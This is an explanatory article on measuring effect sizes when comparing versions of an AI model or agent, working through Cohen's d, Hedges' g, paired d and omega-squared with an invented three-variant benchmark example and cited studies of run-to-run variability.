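# Cohen's d and omega-squared for comparing versions of an AI system, and the thresholds for small, medium and large effects

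## Scores, variation and significance tests: what a comparison of AI variants consists of

An effect size measures how large a difference or association is. It complements a significance test, which measures how surprising a result would be if chance alone were at work. Cohen's d and omega-squared are common effect sizes in the behavioural sciences, and both can be used to compare versions of an AI system. Cohen's d expresses the difference between two versions' mean scores in standard deviations. Omega-squared estimates the proportion of variation in scores that is associated with the choice of version.

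A *variant* is one version of an AI system under comparison: a model, a prompt or an agent design. (An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it use tools and work through a task in many steps.) Developers usually compare variants on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or problems called *items*. A *run* is one complete, independent execution of a variant on the benchmark. Each run gives one overall score, most often accuracy, the percentage of items solved. Many published comparisons report only that score. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count in which only 16 percent of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

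The calculations from here on use an invented example. Three variants of one agent, A, B and C, each complete 10 independent runs on the same benchmark. Their mean accuracies are 60, 62 and 65 percent, and the standard deviation between runs is 4 percentage points for each variant. B scores 2 percentage points above A, C scores 3 above B, and C scores 5 above A. These are raw differences, meaning differences in the original units.

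### Why one variant gets different scores

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally picking each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature 0 the output should be the same every time, but rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers batch requests still occasionally change a token. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve configurations of coding agents ten times each on the 500 software problems of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Within each configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and temperature 0 did not reduce the variation.

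A small change matters because everything the model writes afterwards depends on it. In one case that Bjarnason and colleagues trace, two runs at temperature 0 produced the same text for 93 tokens and then differed by one word. As a result, their first search commands were different. The first run searched a single file and ended in a broken patch, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the problem.

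Grading can also add variation. *LiveMCPBench*, a benchmark of 95 tool-use tasks, uses a language model as judge, which writes new grading criteria each time. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of a single configuration on it, with scores from 57.9 to 76.8 percent and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. On SWE-bench Verified, where automated tests do the grading, the standard deviations were 0.7 to 1.8 points. The invented standard deviation of 4 points would be high for a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified but unremarkable for a short one with a model as judge.

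Items whose results change from run to run tend to be near the limit of what a variant can do. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five identical runs of a coding agent, which passed 15 of 32 test points every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

Items also differ in difficulty, so a different set of questions would have given a different score even if the variant answered every question the same way each time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen stock of similar questions. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the score on a single item then splits into two parts:

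variance of a score = variance between items + average variance within an item

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation between items data noise and the variation within items prediction noise. Averaging over repeated runs reduces prediction noise, but only adding items reduces data noise. Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found that on 99 programming problems, repetition could narrow the uncertainty about a model's score on new problems by at most 23 percent, and by 14 percent for the median of 16 models.

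The claim being made determines whether the calculation should include variation between items. In *New Report* (February 2026), the US standards institute NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Two models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when the evidence for a difference in generalized accuracy is weak. In the invented example, all 30 runs use the same items, so the 4 points reflect only variation between runs, and the calculations below concern benchmark accuracy.

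### Samples, units and standard errors

The ten runs of variant A are a *sample*. The *population* is the full set of runs that A could produce under the same conditions, and its mean is what a developer wants to know. The *mean* of the sample, x̄, is the sum of the scores divided by their number n. The *standard deviation*, s, describes how far single scores typically lie from that mean:

s = √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ]

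Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects for scores lying closer to their own sample's mean than to the population mean.

The calculations that follow depend on what n counts. The *unit of analysis* is whatever the analysis treats as one independent observation, such as a run, an item, a task or a person. Parsons, Teare and Sitch (2018), in *Unit of analysis issues in laboratory-based research*, start from the experimental unit, which is the smallest thing that an experimenter can assign independently to a treatment. A laboratory that tests each patient's blood sample five times learns more about the test, but the number of patients stays the same. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives a computing example in which a simulation that sends a million data packets in one run has one experimental unit, observed a million times. By default, he recommends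 reducing each independent run to one number and computing the statistics from those numbers. The invented example does this, so if its benchmark had 100 items, each variant would have 1,000 graded answers but n would still be 10.

The *standard error* describes how far the sample mean would typically fall from the population mean if someone repeated the whole experiment:

SE = s / √n

The standard error for each invented variant is 4 / √10, or about 1.26 points. It shrinks as n grows because more runs give a more precise estimate of the mean, but the standard deviation settles near its population value because more runs do not make the scores any more alike.

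The standard error of the difference between two independent means combines the standard errors of both. For any two of the three variants, it is √(1.26² + 1.26²), or about 1.79 points.

### p-values, confidence intervals and power

A significance test begins with a *null hypothesis*, usually that the two population means are equal. The t-test, a common choice for two independent groups, divides the observed difference in means by its standard error. For C against A, t = 5 / 1.79 = 2.8. The *p-value* is the probability of a test statistic at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the null hypothesis and all the test's other assumptions were true. Here p is about 0.012. By convention, many researchers call a result "statistically significant" when p is 0.05 or less.

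A *95% confidence interval* turns the same ingredients into a range of differences reasonably compatible with the data. With ten runs in each group it extends 2.10 standard errors to either side of the observed difference, about 3.8 points. The multiplier comes from the t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in s, and it approaches 1.96 in large samples. Taking each pair on its own gives:

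| Comparison | Raw difference (points) | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| B − A | 2 | −1.8 to 5.8 | 0.28 |
| C − B | 3 | −0.8 to 6.8 | 0.11 |
| C − A | 5 | 1.2 to 8.8 | 0.012 |

The p-value of 0.28 for B against A is calculated on the assumption that the two variants are equally good, so it cannot be the probability that they are. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists this error first among 25. A large p-value also does not show that there is no difference, since the interval for B − A includes an improvement of 5 points as well as zero. The 95 percent describes the method used to compute the interval. If the assumptions hold, intervals computed this way will contain the true difference in 95 percent of repeated experiments, but any single interval either contains it or does not. *Inferences of p-values,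 statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026), a review of 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, found these misunderstandings in every group, from students to statisticians.

*Power* is the probability, before anyone collects the data, that a test will reach significance if the true difference has a stated size. With ten runs per variant and a standard deviation of 4, a true difference of 5 points gives a power of about 75 percent. A true difference of 2 points gives less than 20 percent, so a developer who tested a real improvement of that size would usually come away without a significant result. For a power of 80 percent at the 0.05 level, a standard approximation gives the number of runs needed per variant:

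n = 2 × s² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (difference)²

Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 63 runs of each invented variant. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, it would take 9 runs, and detecting a 1-point difference would take 36. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed, because the difference is squared in the denominator.

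### Independent and paired comparisons

The comparisons in the table are *independent*. Run 3 of variant A is related to run 3 of variant C only by its number, so shuffling the runs within a variant would not change any result. In a *paired* comparison, each observation on one side is matched with one on the other, and the analysis uses the differences within pairs. Observations are usually paired by item, because two variants can answer the same question.

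Wang compares the two designs to school exams. If one student scores 50 percent on this year's exam and another 60 percent on last year's, the second may simply have had easier questions. If both sat the same exam, that explanation falls away, and the same 10 points are stronger evidence. In symbols, pairing subtracts a term from the variance of the difference:

SE(paired)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × r × SE(A) × SE(B)

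Here r is the correlation between the two variants' scores across items. It is high when the same items are hard for both. With equal standard errors and r = 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be with r = 0.

Wang compares two models with accuracies near 50 percent on HumanEval, a programming benchmark of 164 questions. In an unpaired comparison, the models must differ by about 11 points for p to fall below 0.05. Pairing by question lowers this to about 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps this much because pairing has already removed most of the variation in difficulty, leaving mainly the variation between answers to the same question. Zhou's smaller figures are consistent with this, because they are for a single model's score, where all the variation in difficulty remains.

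Pairing by item also changes the unit of analysis from the run to the item. A paired test over items supports a claim about similar questions, whereas the test over ten runs in the invented example supports a claim about further runs on this benchmark.

### Whether, how much, and whether it matters

A comparison of variants has to establish whether there is a difference, how large it is, and whether it matters. A significance test addresses only the first of these, and with enough runs, a difference of a tenth of a point will become significant. Greenland and colleagues imagine two trials that both observe a difference of 3. With a standard error of 2 in one and 1 in the other, the p-values are 0.13 and 0.003, although the estimated effects are identical. They also show the reverse case, in which differences of 3 and 12, with standard errors of 1 and 4, have the same p-value of 0.003. *The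 ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) introduces the American Statistical Association's statement, which made it a formal principle that a p-value does not measure the size of an effect or the importance of a result.

Kirk's *Practical Significance* distinguishes statistical significance, which concerns whether a result is due to chance or sampling variability, from practical significance, which concerns whether it is useful in the real world. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) shows how much the two can differ. In its experiment, coding agents improved a program that predicts flight delays, with 52 runs for each pairing of agent and model. Switching to a larger model raised the average score by 7.1 standard errors, so there is little doubt that a difference exists. Yet if each model had been run only once, the smaller one would have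 scored higher 28 percent of the time. When the finished programs were scored on flights from a later year, only a third of the improvement over the starting code remained. Practical significance also depends on price. With the same model, the job cost 8 cents a run with one agent and $1.86 with another, and no statistic computed from the scores can settle whether a gain is worth that difference.

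Effect sizes measure how large a difference is. The simplest is the raw difference, such as the 5 points between C and A, which anyone who knows the benchmark can interpret directly. Measures in the d family, including Cohen's d, divide the raw difference by a standard deviation so that it can be compared across tests with different scales. Measures such as omega-squared cover several variants at once and give the share of the total variance in scores that is associated with the choice of variant.

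## Cohen's d: a difference measured in standard deviations

Cohen's d, which takes its name from the American psychologist Jacob Cohen, is the raw difference divided by a standard deviation, the *standardizer*. By default the standardizer is the pooled standard deviation, which combines the variation within the two groups:

s(pooled) = √{ [ (n₁ − 1) × s₁² + (n₂ − 1) × s₂² ] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) }

d = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / s(pooled)

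Pooling averages the two variances, giving the larger group more weight. In the invented example every variant has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so the pooled value is also 4. Dividing the raw differences of 2, 3 and 5 points by 4 gives a d of 0.50 for B against A, 0.75 for C against B and 1.25 for C against A. Subtracting C from A instead of A from C would give −1.25, which is why Jané, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Guide to Effect Sizes and Confidence Intervals*, advise authors to state which group they subtracted from which.

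For independent groups, d is closely related to the t statistic:

d = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Comparing C with A gave t = 2.8, so d is 2.8 × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 1.25. With 40 runs of each variant instead of 10, and the same means and standard deviations, t would double to 5.6 while d stayed at 1.25. Readers can also use the formula to calculate d when a paper reports only t and the group sizes.

The main purpose of dividing by the standard deviation is to compare results measured on different scales. Suppose a new prompt raises an agent's accuracy by 3 points, with a standard deviation between runs of 4. It also raises the agent's average rating from a judge model by 0.3 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The two gains are in different units, but their d values are 0.75 and 0.50, so the gain in accuracy is larger relative to its standard deviation. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating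 and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives an example from psychology, in which one study uses self-reports and another uses physiological measurements.

### Small samples and Glass's delta

With few runs, d tends to come out too large, because the sample standard deviation in the denominator is uncertain and an underestimate raises d by more than an equal overestimate lowers it. If the means differ by 5 points and the true standard deviation is 4, d should be 1.25. A sample standard deviation of 3 would give 1.67 and one of 5 would give 1.00, for an average of 1.33.

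Hedges (1981), in *Distribution Theory for Glass's Estimator of Effect Size and Related Estimators*, worked out the size of this bias and a correction for it. The corrected value usually goes by the name Hedges' g:

g = d × [ 1 − 3 / (4m − 1) ]

Here m is the degrees of freedom of the standard deviation, which is n₁ + n₂ − 2 for a pooled one. For C against A, m is 18 and the factor is 1 − 3/71, or 0.958, so g is about 1.20. The formula in brackets is an approximation, but it differs from the exact factor only in the fourth decimal place. With three runs of each variant, m would be 4 and the factor 0.80, so an uncorrected d would be about 25 percent too high on average.

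Averaging uncorrected values of d from many small experiments does not remove the bias, because each experiment, on average, overestimates the size of the effect. Hedges points out that adding studies only makes the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise. Lakens recommends routinely reporting g, although it differs very little from d in samples of more than 20.

Glass's delta uses the standard deviation of the control group alone:

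Δ = (x̄(new) − x̄(control)) / s(control)

The statistician Gene Glass was considering experiments that compare several treatments with one control. If the analyst pools the standard deviations separately for each treatment-control pair, two treatments with identical raw gains can receive different effect sizes only because their sample standard deviations differ. Hedges replies that this concern does not arise with only two groups. If their populations are equally variable, pooling gives a more precise estimate because it uses the data from both groups.

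Delta is more useful when a change affects the spread of scores as well as their mean. Suppose that variant C had a standard deviation of 6 points instead of 4. The pooled standard deviation for C and A would be 5.1 and d would be 0.98, while delta, with A as the control, would still be 1.25. Delta divides the gain by A's standard deviation alone, so C's wider spread does not affect it. However, delta is less precise, because its standard deviation has 9 degrees of freedom instead of 18, and it needs a larger small-sample correction (a factor of 0.914). As a later section discusses, the right standard deviation for an AI system depends on where the variation in its scores comes from.

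### The chance that one run beats another

Few people have an intuition for standard deviations, but if both variants' scores are normally distributed, d can be converted directly into the chance that a random run of one variant scores higher than a random run of the other.

Take a random run of C and subtract a random run of A. Over many such pairs, the differences average 5 points. Their variance is the sum of the two variances, so their standard deviation is √(4² + 4²), or 5.66 points. C wins whenever the difference is above zero, and zero lies 5 / 5.66 = 0.88 standard deviations below the average difference. In a normal distribution, 81 percent of values lie above that point. In general:

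chance of superiority = Φ(d / √2)

Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean. Φ(d) is the share of the weaker variant's runs that fall below the stronger variant's average.

| d | Chance that a run of the stronger variant beats a run of the weaker | Share of the weaker variant's runs below the stronger one's mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
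| 0.2 | 56% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 69% |
| 0.75 | 70% | 77% |
| 0.8 | 71% | 79% |
| 1.25 | 81% | 89% |

Version B is better than version A by half a standard deviation, but a developer who ran each once would see A score higher about 36 percent of the time.

A win rate can also be converted back to d. In the flight-delay experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the smaller model would have won 28 percent of single-run comparisons. If the scores were roughly normal, that corresponds to a d of about 0.8.

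### How precisely ten runs determine d

Like any estimate from a sample, d has a standard error. Jané and colleagues give this approximation for two independent groups:

SE(d) = √[ (n₁ + n₂) / (n₁ × n₂) + d² / (2 × (n₁ + n₂)) ]

The first term comes from uncertainty in the two means and the second from uncertainty in the standard deviation. For C against A, the terms are 0.200 and 0.039, which give a standard error of 0.49. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of d.

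| Comparison | d | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval for d |
|---|---|---|---|
| B − A | 0.50 | 0.48 | −0.4 to 1.4 |
| C − B | 0.75 | 0.72 | −0.2 to 1.7 |
| C − A | 1.25 | 1.20 | 0.3 to 2.2 |

The interval for C against A is wide. At its lower end, a run of C would beat a run of A 58 percent of the time, and at its upper end, 94 percent. The p-value of 0.012 makes it fairly clear that C is better than A in this example, but ten runs of each are too few to estimate d precisely. To narrow the interval to 0.2 on either side of d, a developer would need about 230 runs of each variant.

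Lakens gives an example of the same size, in which two groups of ten people each rate a different film. Cohen's d is 1.13, with an interval from 0.16 to 2.06, and he concludes that the data give hardly any idea of how large the difference is.

### Paired differences

Paired comparisons have their own version of d, the *paired d*, often written d_z. It is the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences:

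d_z = mean of the differences / s(diff)

The standard deviation of the differences depends on r, the correlation between the two sets of scores:

s(diff) = √( s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂ )

If both sets have the same standard deviation s, this simplifies to s × √(2(1 − r)). Dividing the raw difference by it gives the link to the ordinary d:

d_z = d / √(2(1 − r))

Suppose that the ten scores of A and of C had come from ten different benchmarks, the same ten for both, with means of 60 and 65 and standard deviations of 4 as before. The raw difference is 5 points and the ordinary d is 1.25, whatever the correlation. The paired d is different in every row:

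| Correlation r | Standard deviation of the differences | Paired d |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.66 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 2.53 | 1.98 |
| 0.9 | 1.79 | 2.80 |

The ordinary d and the paired d are equal when the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.5. Above that, the paired d is larger, because pairing removes more of the variation that the two sets share. In an example from Jané and colleagues, the ordinary d is 0.43. With the same means and standard deviations, the paired d is 0.31 at a correlation of 0.05 and 1.24 at a correlation of 0.95.

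Statisticians disagree about whether the paired d exaggerates an effect. Lakens cites Dunlap and colleagues (1996), who argue that it does, because a correlation between measurements makes an effect easier to detect without making it bigger. Lakens himself says the two versions describe different things. If the same ten people had rated both films in his example, with a correlation of 0.73 between their ratings, d would rise from 1.13 to 1.50. The ordinary d implies that a random viewer's rating of the first film is higher than another random viewer's rating of the second 79 percent of the time. The paired d implies that 93 percent of people who see both prefer the first. Both percentages are correct answers to different questions, and some questions, such as how much people slow down after making a mistake, make sense only when each person is compared with themselves.

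The paired d is also the natural one to use when planning a paired experiment. To reach 95 percent power in the film example, a researcher would need 44 people in two separate groups but only 8 who watched both films. But for comparing results across studies, Lakens recommends dividing the raw difference by the average of the two standard deviations, even when the data are paired. If the two standard deviations are equal, this gives the ordinary d.

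### Recognising a paired d in a published paper

Many papers print "Cohen's d" without saying which version they mean. A paired t-test offers a clue, because its t statistic is the mean difference divided by s(diff)/√n, where n is the number of pairs. It follows that

d_z = t / √n

Cohen's d can be applied to the results in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026). Six language models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models. For each model and task, one score measured how similar the sequence of tools was across the ten runs, and another measured how similar the arguments were (the details passed to each tool, such as a date or a search phrase). Both scores ranged from 0 to 1, and the averages were 0.87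 for sequences and 0.69 for arguments. The models generally chose the same tools in the same order but varied more in the arguments.

The paper reports a paired t of 8.41 and a d of 0.75, which is probably a paired d. With 125 pairs, a paired d would be 8.41 / √125 = 0.75, while the formula for independent groups would give 1.06. This is not certain, because the paper gives the figure of 125 only for a separate check on the reliability of the sequence score, and six models and 19 tasks make 114 pairs, which would give a paired d of 0.79. An ordinary d estimated from the published confidence intervals is about 0.77, so the choice makes little difference here. The values are close because the correlation between the two scores seems to be near 0.5, the point at which paired and ordinary d are equal.

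The same paper reports a second d that looks almost identical but has a different standardizer. Arguments were less consistent on deliberately vague tasks, such as "What should I focus on this week?" (average 0.52), than on clearly specified ones (average 0.72), with a d of 0.74. The two groups consist of different tasks, so the standardizer is the spread of scores within groups, not the spread of paired differences.

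Yagubyan goes on to conclude that clear instructions matter more for consistency than the choice of model, because the d of 0.74 exceeds the 0.08 that the paper reports for models. The second number is a share of variance, though, and the two scales are not comparable. For two groups that contain proportions p and q of the observations, the conversion is

share of variance = d² / (d² + 1/(pq))

Four of the 19 tasks were vague, so p is 0.21 and q is 0.79. A d of 0.74 then corresponds to a share of variance of about 0.08, the same as for models, so the reported effect sizes do not support ranking either effect above the other.

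### Similar spreads and representative means

The usual interpretation of d assumes that the two groups have similar spreads, so that the pooled standard deviation describes both. When one variant's scores vary much more than the other's, the pooled value describes neither, and the choice between d and Glass's delta changes the effect size. The chance of superiority and the confidence interval also assume roughly normal scores.

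The mean must also be a fair summary of the data. Suppose a fourth variant, D, scores 66 percent in nine runs and crashes partway through the tenth, scoring 20. Its mean is 61.4 percent and its standard deviation is 14.5 points. Compared with A, which has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 4, D has a d of only 0.13, and the normal formula gives it a 54 percent chance of beating A. If A's scores are normal, the true chance is about 84 percent, because D beats nearly every run of A when it does not crash. A developer would want to know that D usually wins and that it sometimes fails completely, but d shows neither. Cliff's delta, which a later section explains, compares the scores by rank and would at least show that D usually wins.

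### The case for raw differences

Baguley (2009), in *Standardized or simple effect size*, argues that for most purposes researchers should report the raw difference rather than a standardized one. His main objection is that d depends on the standard deviation, which can change for reasons unrelated to the effect.

Measurement error is one such reason. Imagine that A and C receive their scores from an unreliable judge, whose random errors raise the standard deviation between runs from 4 points to 5. C's expected lead is still 5 points, but d falls from 1.25 to 1.00. A correction exists:

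corrected d = observed d / √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that is not measurement error. Here it is 16/25, or 0.64, and dividing 1.00 by √0.64 gives the original 1.25. According to Baguley, few researchers make this correction, and those who do often use reliability figures that leave out some sources of error.

The choice of participants also affects d. The same raw difference gives a larger d in a homogeneous group than in a varied one. Recruiting only from the two ends of a scale, a common way to increase power, also inflates standardized effects, even though the relationship in raw units barely changes. As the film ratings illustrate, paired and independent designs can give different values of d for identical scores.

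These distortions can reverse a conclusion. Baguley describes a dispute over auditory negative priming, the slowing of people's responses to a sound they have just had to ignore. In an experiment by Buchner and Mayr, the slowdown was 86 milliseconds for older adults and 53 for younger ones. The older adults' d was smaller, at 0.58 against 0.83, because their responses varied more. Buchner and Mayr argue that effect sizes of this kind helped create a mistaken belief about how the phenomenon changes with age.

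Raw differences are also easier to interpret for people who know the measure. Most researchers understand that a shift of 2 points on a five-point rating scale is substantial, but a d of 0.25 could be a large raw shift in a noisy sample or a small one in a uniform sample. A raw difference with a confidence interval reports the effect's size and uncertainty separately. Standardizing combines size and variability in a single number, and each further correction adds another chance of error.

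Baguley allows an exception for comparing similar effects measured in different units, but warns that dividing by a standard deviation does not by itself make such a comparison legitimate. He suggests first looking for a common scale that is meaningful in itself, such as financial cost or the percentage of the maximum possible score.

### Meta-analysis and power calculations

The main reply comes from researchers who need to combine studies. A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments, and it cannot average milliseconds with questionnaire points. Lakens considers standardized effect sizes useful mainly because they let researchers combine results in this way and help them plan the next study.

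When pooling d values in this way, however, Hedges assumes that the scales in different experiments are linear transformations of one another, like Celsius and Fahrenheit, and that the treatment would have the same effect in every experiment if they all used one scale. Two versions of an intelligence test may come close to meeting these assumptions, but accuracy on a coding benchmark and a judge's rating of writing style probably do not, so an average of their d values would have no clear meaning.

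Power calculations need the ratio of the difference to the standard deviation, which is d. The formula for the number of runs in the previous section simplifies to

n = 15.7 / d²

For a d of 0.75 and 80 percent power, this gives 28 runs of each variant. A developer who already knows the standard deviation between runs can get the same answer from the raw difference, so d is necessary only when the measure is new and nobody knows how much its scores vary. A researcher can then plan for a d of 0.5 without knowing the difference or the standard deviation.

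The two positions overlap. Baguley wants authors to publish enough descriptive statistics for others to calculate whatever effect size they need, and Lakens also asks for means, standard deviations and sample sizes. A meta-analyst can then compute d for independent groups even if the paper doesn't report it. A paired d also requires the correlation between the paired scores or the t statistic. When two variants are compared on one familiar benchmark, their scores share units that readers already understand, so Baguley's argument is stronger and d is best treated as a supplement to the raw difference.

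An estimated d is also an unreliable basis for planning the number of runs. If the true value for C against A could lie between 0.3 and 2.2, confirming the difference could take anywhere from a handful of runs per variant to more than 180. Published values also tend to be too high, because journals prefer significant results and small studies reach significance mainly when they happen to overestimate the effect. Lakens therefore advises against choosing a sample size from a power calculation alone unless a very accurate estimate of the effect is available.

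## Omega-squared: the share of variation that goes with the choice of variant

Cohen's d compares two variants at a time, so comparing every pair among ten variants takes 45 values of d. Omega-squared gives one number for the whole set. It comes from the analysis of variance, or ANOVA, the usual significance test for three or more means.

### How ANOVA splits the variation

A one-way ANOVA is one in which the groups differ in a single respect, here the variant. In the invented example, the 30 runs have an overall mean of 62.33 percent, and each run's distance from that mean has two parts. A run of C that scores 68 is 5.67 points above the overall mean. Of these, 2.67 points separate C's mean from the overall mean and 3 points separate the run from C's mean. Squaring each part and adding up over all the runs gives two *sums of squares*:

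SS(between) = 10 × [(60 − 62.33)² + (62 − 62.33)² + (65 − 62.33)²] = 126.7

SS(within) = 3 × 9 × 4² = 432

The second line is short because the squared distances within a variant add up to n − 1 times its variance. The two sums add up to the total of 558.7.

Dividing each sum by its degrees of freedom gives a *mean square*. The three variant means have two degrees of freedom, because the overall mean and any two of them determine the third. Calculating the three means leaves 27 degrees of freedom for the 30 runs.

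| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between variants | 126.7 | 2 | 63.3 |
| Within variants | 432.0 | 27 | 16.0 |
| Total | 558.7 | 29 | |

The test statistic F is the ratio of the two mean squares, 63.3 / 16.0 = 3.96. If the three population means were equal, both mean squares would estimate the variance between runs of a single variant, and F would be around 1. In that case, the probability of an F of 3.96 or more would be about 0.03. The standard notation for this result is F(2, 27) = 3.96, p = 0.03.

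### Why eta-squared is too high

The simplest measure of effect size for an ANOVA is eta-squared, the share of the total sum of squares that lies between the groups:

η² = SS(between) / SS(total) = 126.7 / 558.7 = 0.227

The figure of 22.7 percent describes these 30 runs exactly, but it is too high as an estimate for all the runs that the variants could produce, because sample means differ by chance even when the population means are equal. Each mean in the example has a standard error of 1.26 points, so three identical variants would still get three different averages, and SS(between) would average 2 × 16 = 32 instead of zero.

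With k variants, N runs in total and no true difference, the average is

average η² = (k − 1) / (N − 1)

The N scores have N − 1 degrees of freedom, k − 1 of which are between the k variants. When chance is the only source of variation, each degree of freedom contributes the same amount of variation on average, so eta-squared averages (k − 1)/(N − 1). For three identical variants with 10 runs each, that is 2/29, or 0.069. For four identical variants with 5 runs each, it is 3/19, or 0.158, which is above the conventional cut-off of 0.14 for a large effect. For ten identical prompts with 3 runs each, a plausible design for a quick screening, it is 9/29, or 0.31.

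Eta-squared is still biased upward when the groups really differ. Lakens (2015), in *Why you should use omega squared*, simulated experiments with four groups of 20 people and a true share of 0.059, and eta-squared averaged 0.094. A researcher who used that average to plan a study with 80 percent power would recruit 112 people instead of the 180 needed, and the study would have only 57 percent power. With a true share of 0.01, the bias was larger than the true share in groups of up to 70 people.

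Eta-squared can be well above omega-squared even in a large sample if the sample is split into many groups. *Demystifying Omega Squared* (Kroes and Finley, 2023) analyses an experiment with 553 participants in 17 groups, where eta-squared is 0.075 but omega-squared is only 0.047.

### Deriving omega-squared

The quantity to estimate is a ratio of variances in the population:

ω² = σ²(variants) / [σ²(variants) + σ²(runs)]

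Here σ²(variants) is the variance of the variants' true means and σ²(runs) is the variance between runs of the same variant. Nobody can observe either directly, but statistical theory gives the value that each mean square would have on average if someone repeated the experiment many times. With equal numbers of runs, these expected mean squares are:

expected MS(within) = σ²(runs)

expected MS(between) = σ²(runs) + [N / (k − 1)] × σ²(variants)

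Subtracting the first from the second removes the run-to-run variance. Solving for σ²(variants), with the observed mean squares in place of the expected ones, gives

estimated σ²(variants) = [(k − 1) / N] × [MS(between) − MS(within)] = (2/30) × (63.3 − 16.0) = 3.16

The variance of the three sample means, dividing by three, is 4.22. Chance alone would produce about a quarter of that, and subtracting it leaves 3.16. The estimate of σ²(runs) is 16, so omega-squared is 3.16 / (3.16 + 16), or 0.165.

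Analysts usually work from the sums of squares, and some algebra turns the same estimate into

ω² = [SS(between) − (k − 1) × MS(within)] / [SS(total) + MS(within)]

For the example, this is (126.7 − 32) / (558.7 + 16) = 0.165. The 32 is the between-variant sum of squares that three identical variants would show on average. The 16 is MS(within), added to the denominator to make up for one missing run's worth of random variation. The total sum of squares from 30 runs contains only 29 runs' worth because the scores lie closer to their own overall mean than to the population's.

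Another version needs only F and the sample size:

ω² = (k − 1)(F − 1) / [(k − 1)(F − 1) + N]

With F = 3.96, the formula again gives 0.165. The correction is easy to see because an F of 1, the value to expect from chance, gives an omega-squared of zero. Readers can also use the formula to correct published results from a one-way design. Lakens uses the example of F(1, 38) = 3.47. The degrees of freedom add up to 39, so there are 40 observations, and omega-squared is 2.47 / 42.47 = 0.058, compared with an eta-squared of 0.084.

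Software for power calculations often asks for Cohen's f instead, which is the standard deviation of the group means divided by the standard deviation within groups:

f = √[ω² / (1 − ω²)]

In the example, f is 0.44, so the variants' true means typically lie an estimated 0.44 standard deviations from their overall mean. For two groups of equal size, f is half of d.

### Epsilon-squared and the history of the correction

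Omega-squared has an older relative, epsilon-squared, which makes the same subtraction but leaves the denominator alone:

ε² = [SS(between) − (k − 1) × MS(within)] / SS(total) = 94.7 / 558.7 = 0.169

Kroes and Finley trace omega-squared back to the statistician Karl Pearson, who defined eta in 1905 as the "correlation ratio". Ronald Fisher brought eta-squared into the analysis of variance in the 1920s. In 1935 Truman Kelley recognised that eta-squared was biased and proposed epsilon-squared. William Hays introduced omega-squared in a 1963 textbook, where his only explanation for the name was that omega was a "relatively neutral symbol".

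The two corrections differ because Kelley and Hays started from different versions of the population formula (Okada, 2016, *Negative estimate of variance-accounted-for effect size*). Kelley wrote the share as one minus the ratio of error variance to total variance and replaced each variance with an unbiased estimate, which gives 1 − 16 / 19.26 in the example. Hays split the total variance into the components that ANOVA assumes, then estimated the numerator and denominator separately. Both methods are legitimate, but neither is perfectly unbiased, because a ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased.

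For decades many statisticians preferred omega-squared to epsilon-squared because they believed it was less biased, largely because of a 1975 simulation. Okada (2013), in *Is Omega Squared Less Biased?*, repeated the comparison with a million simulated experiments per condition and found that epsilon-squared was less biased. Lakens suspects that the older study used a poor random number generator and too few simulations. Okada also found that omega-squared had the smallest typical error in every condition, counting both bias and random scatter. The two differ by only 0.004 in the invented example, so choosing between them matters far less than using either one instead of eta-squared.

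Researchers report eta-squared far more often than omega-squared. Kroes and Finley searched PsycINFO, a psychology database, for publications from 2019 and 2020 and found 454 with a symbol for eta-squared or its partial form, and 18 with one for omega-squared. They also cite a count of articles from 2009 and 2010 in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, which found 32 uses of eta-squared and one of omega-squared. Convenience explains much of the difference. SPSS, a statistics program popular among psychologists, did not calculate omega-squared until 2020, and then only for one-way designs with independent groups. Another possible reason is that eta-squared gives larger numbers, which look better in a paper.

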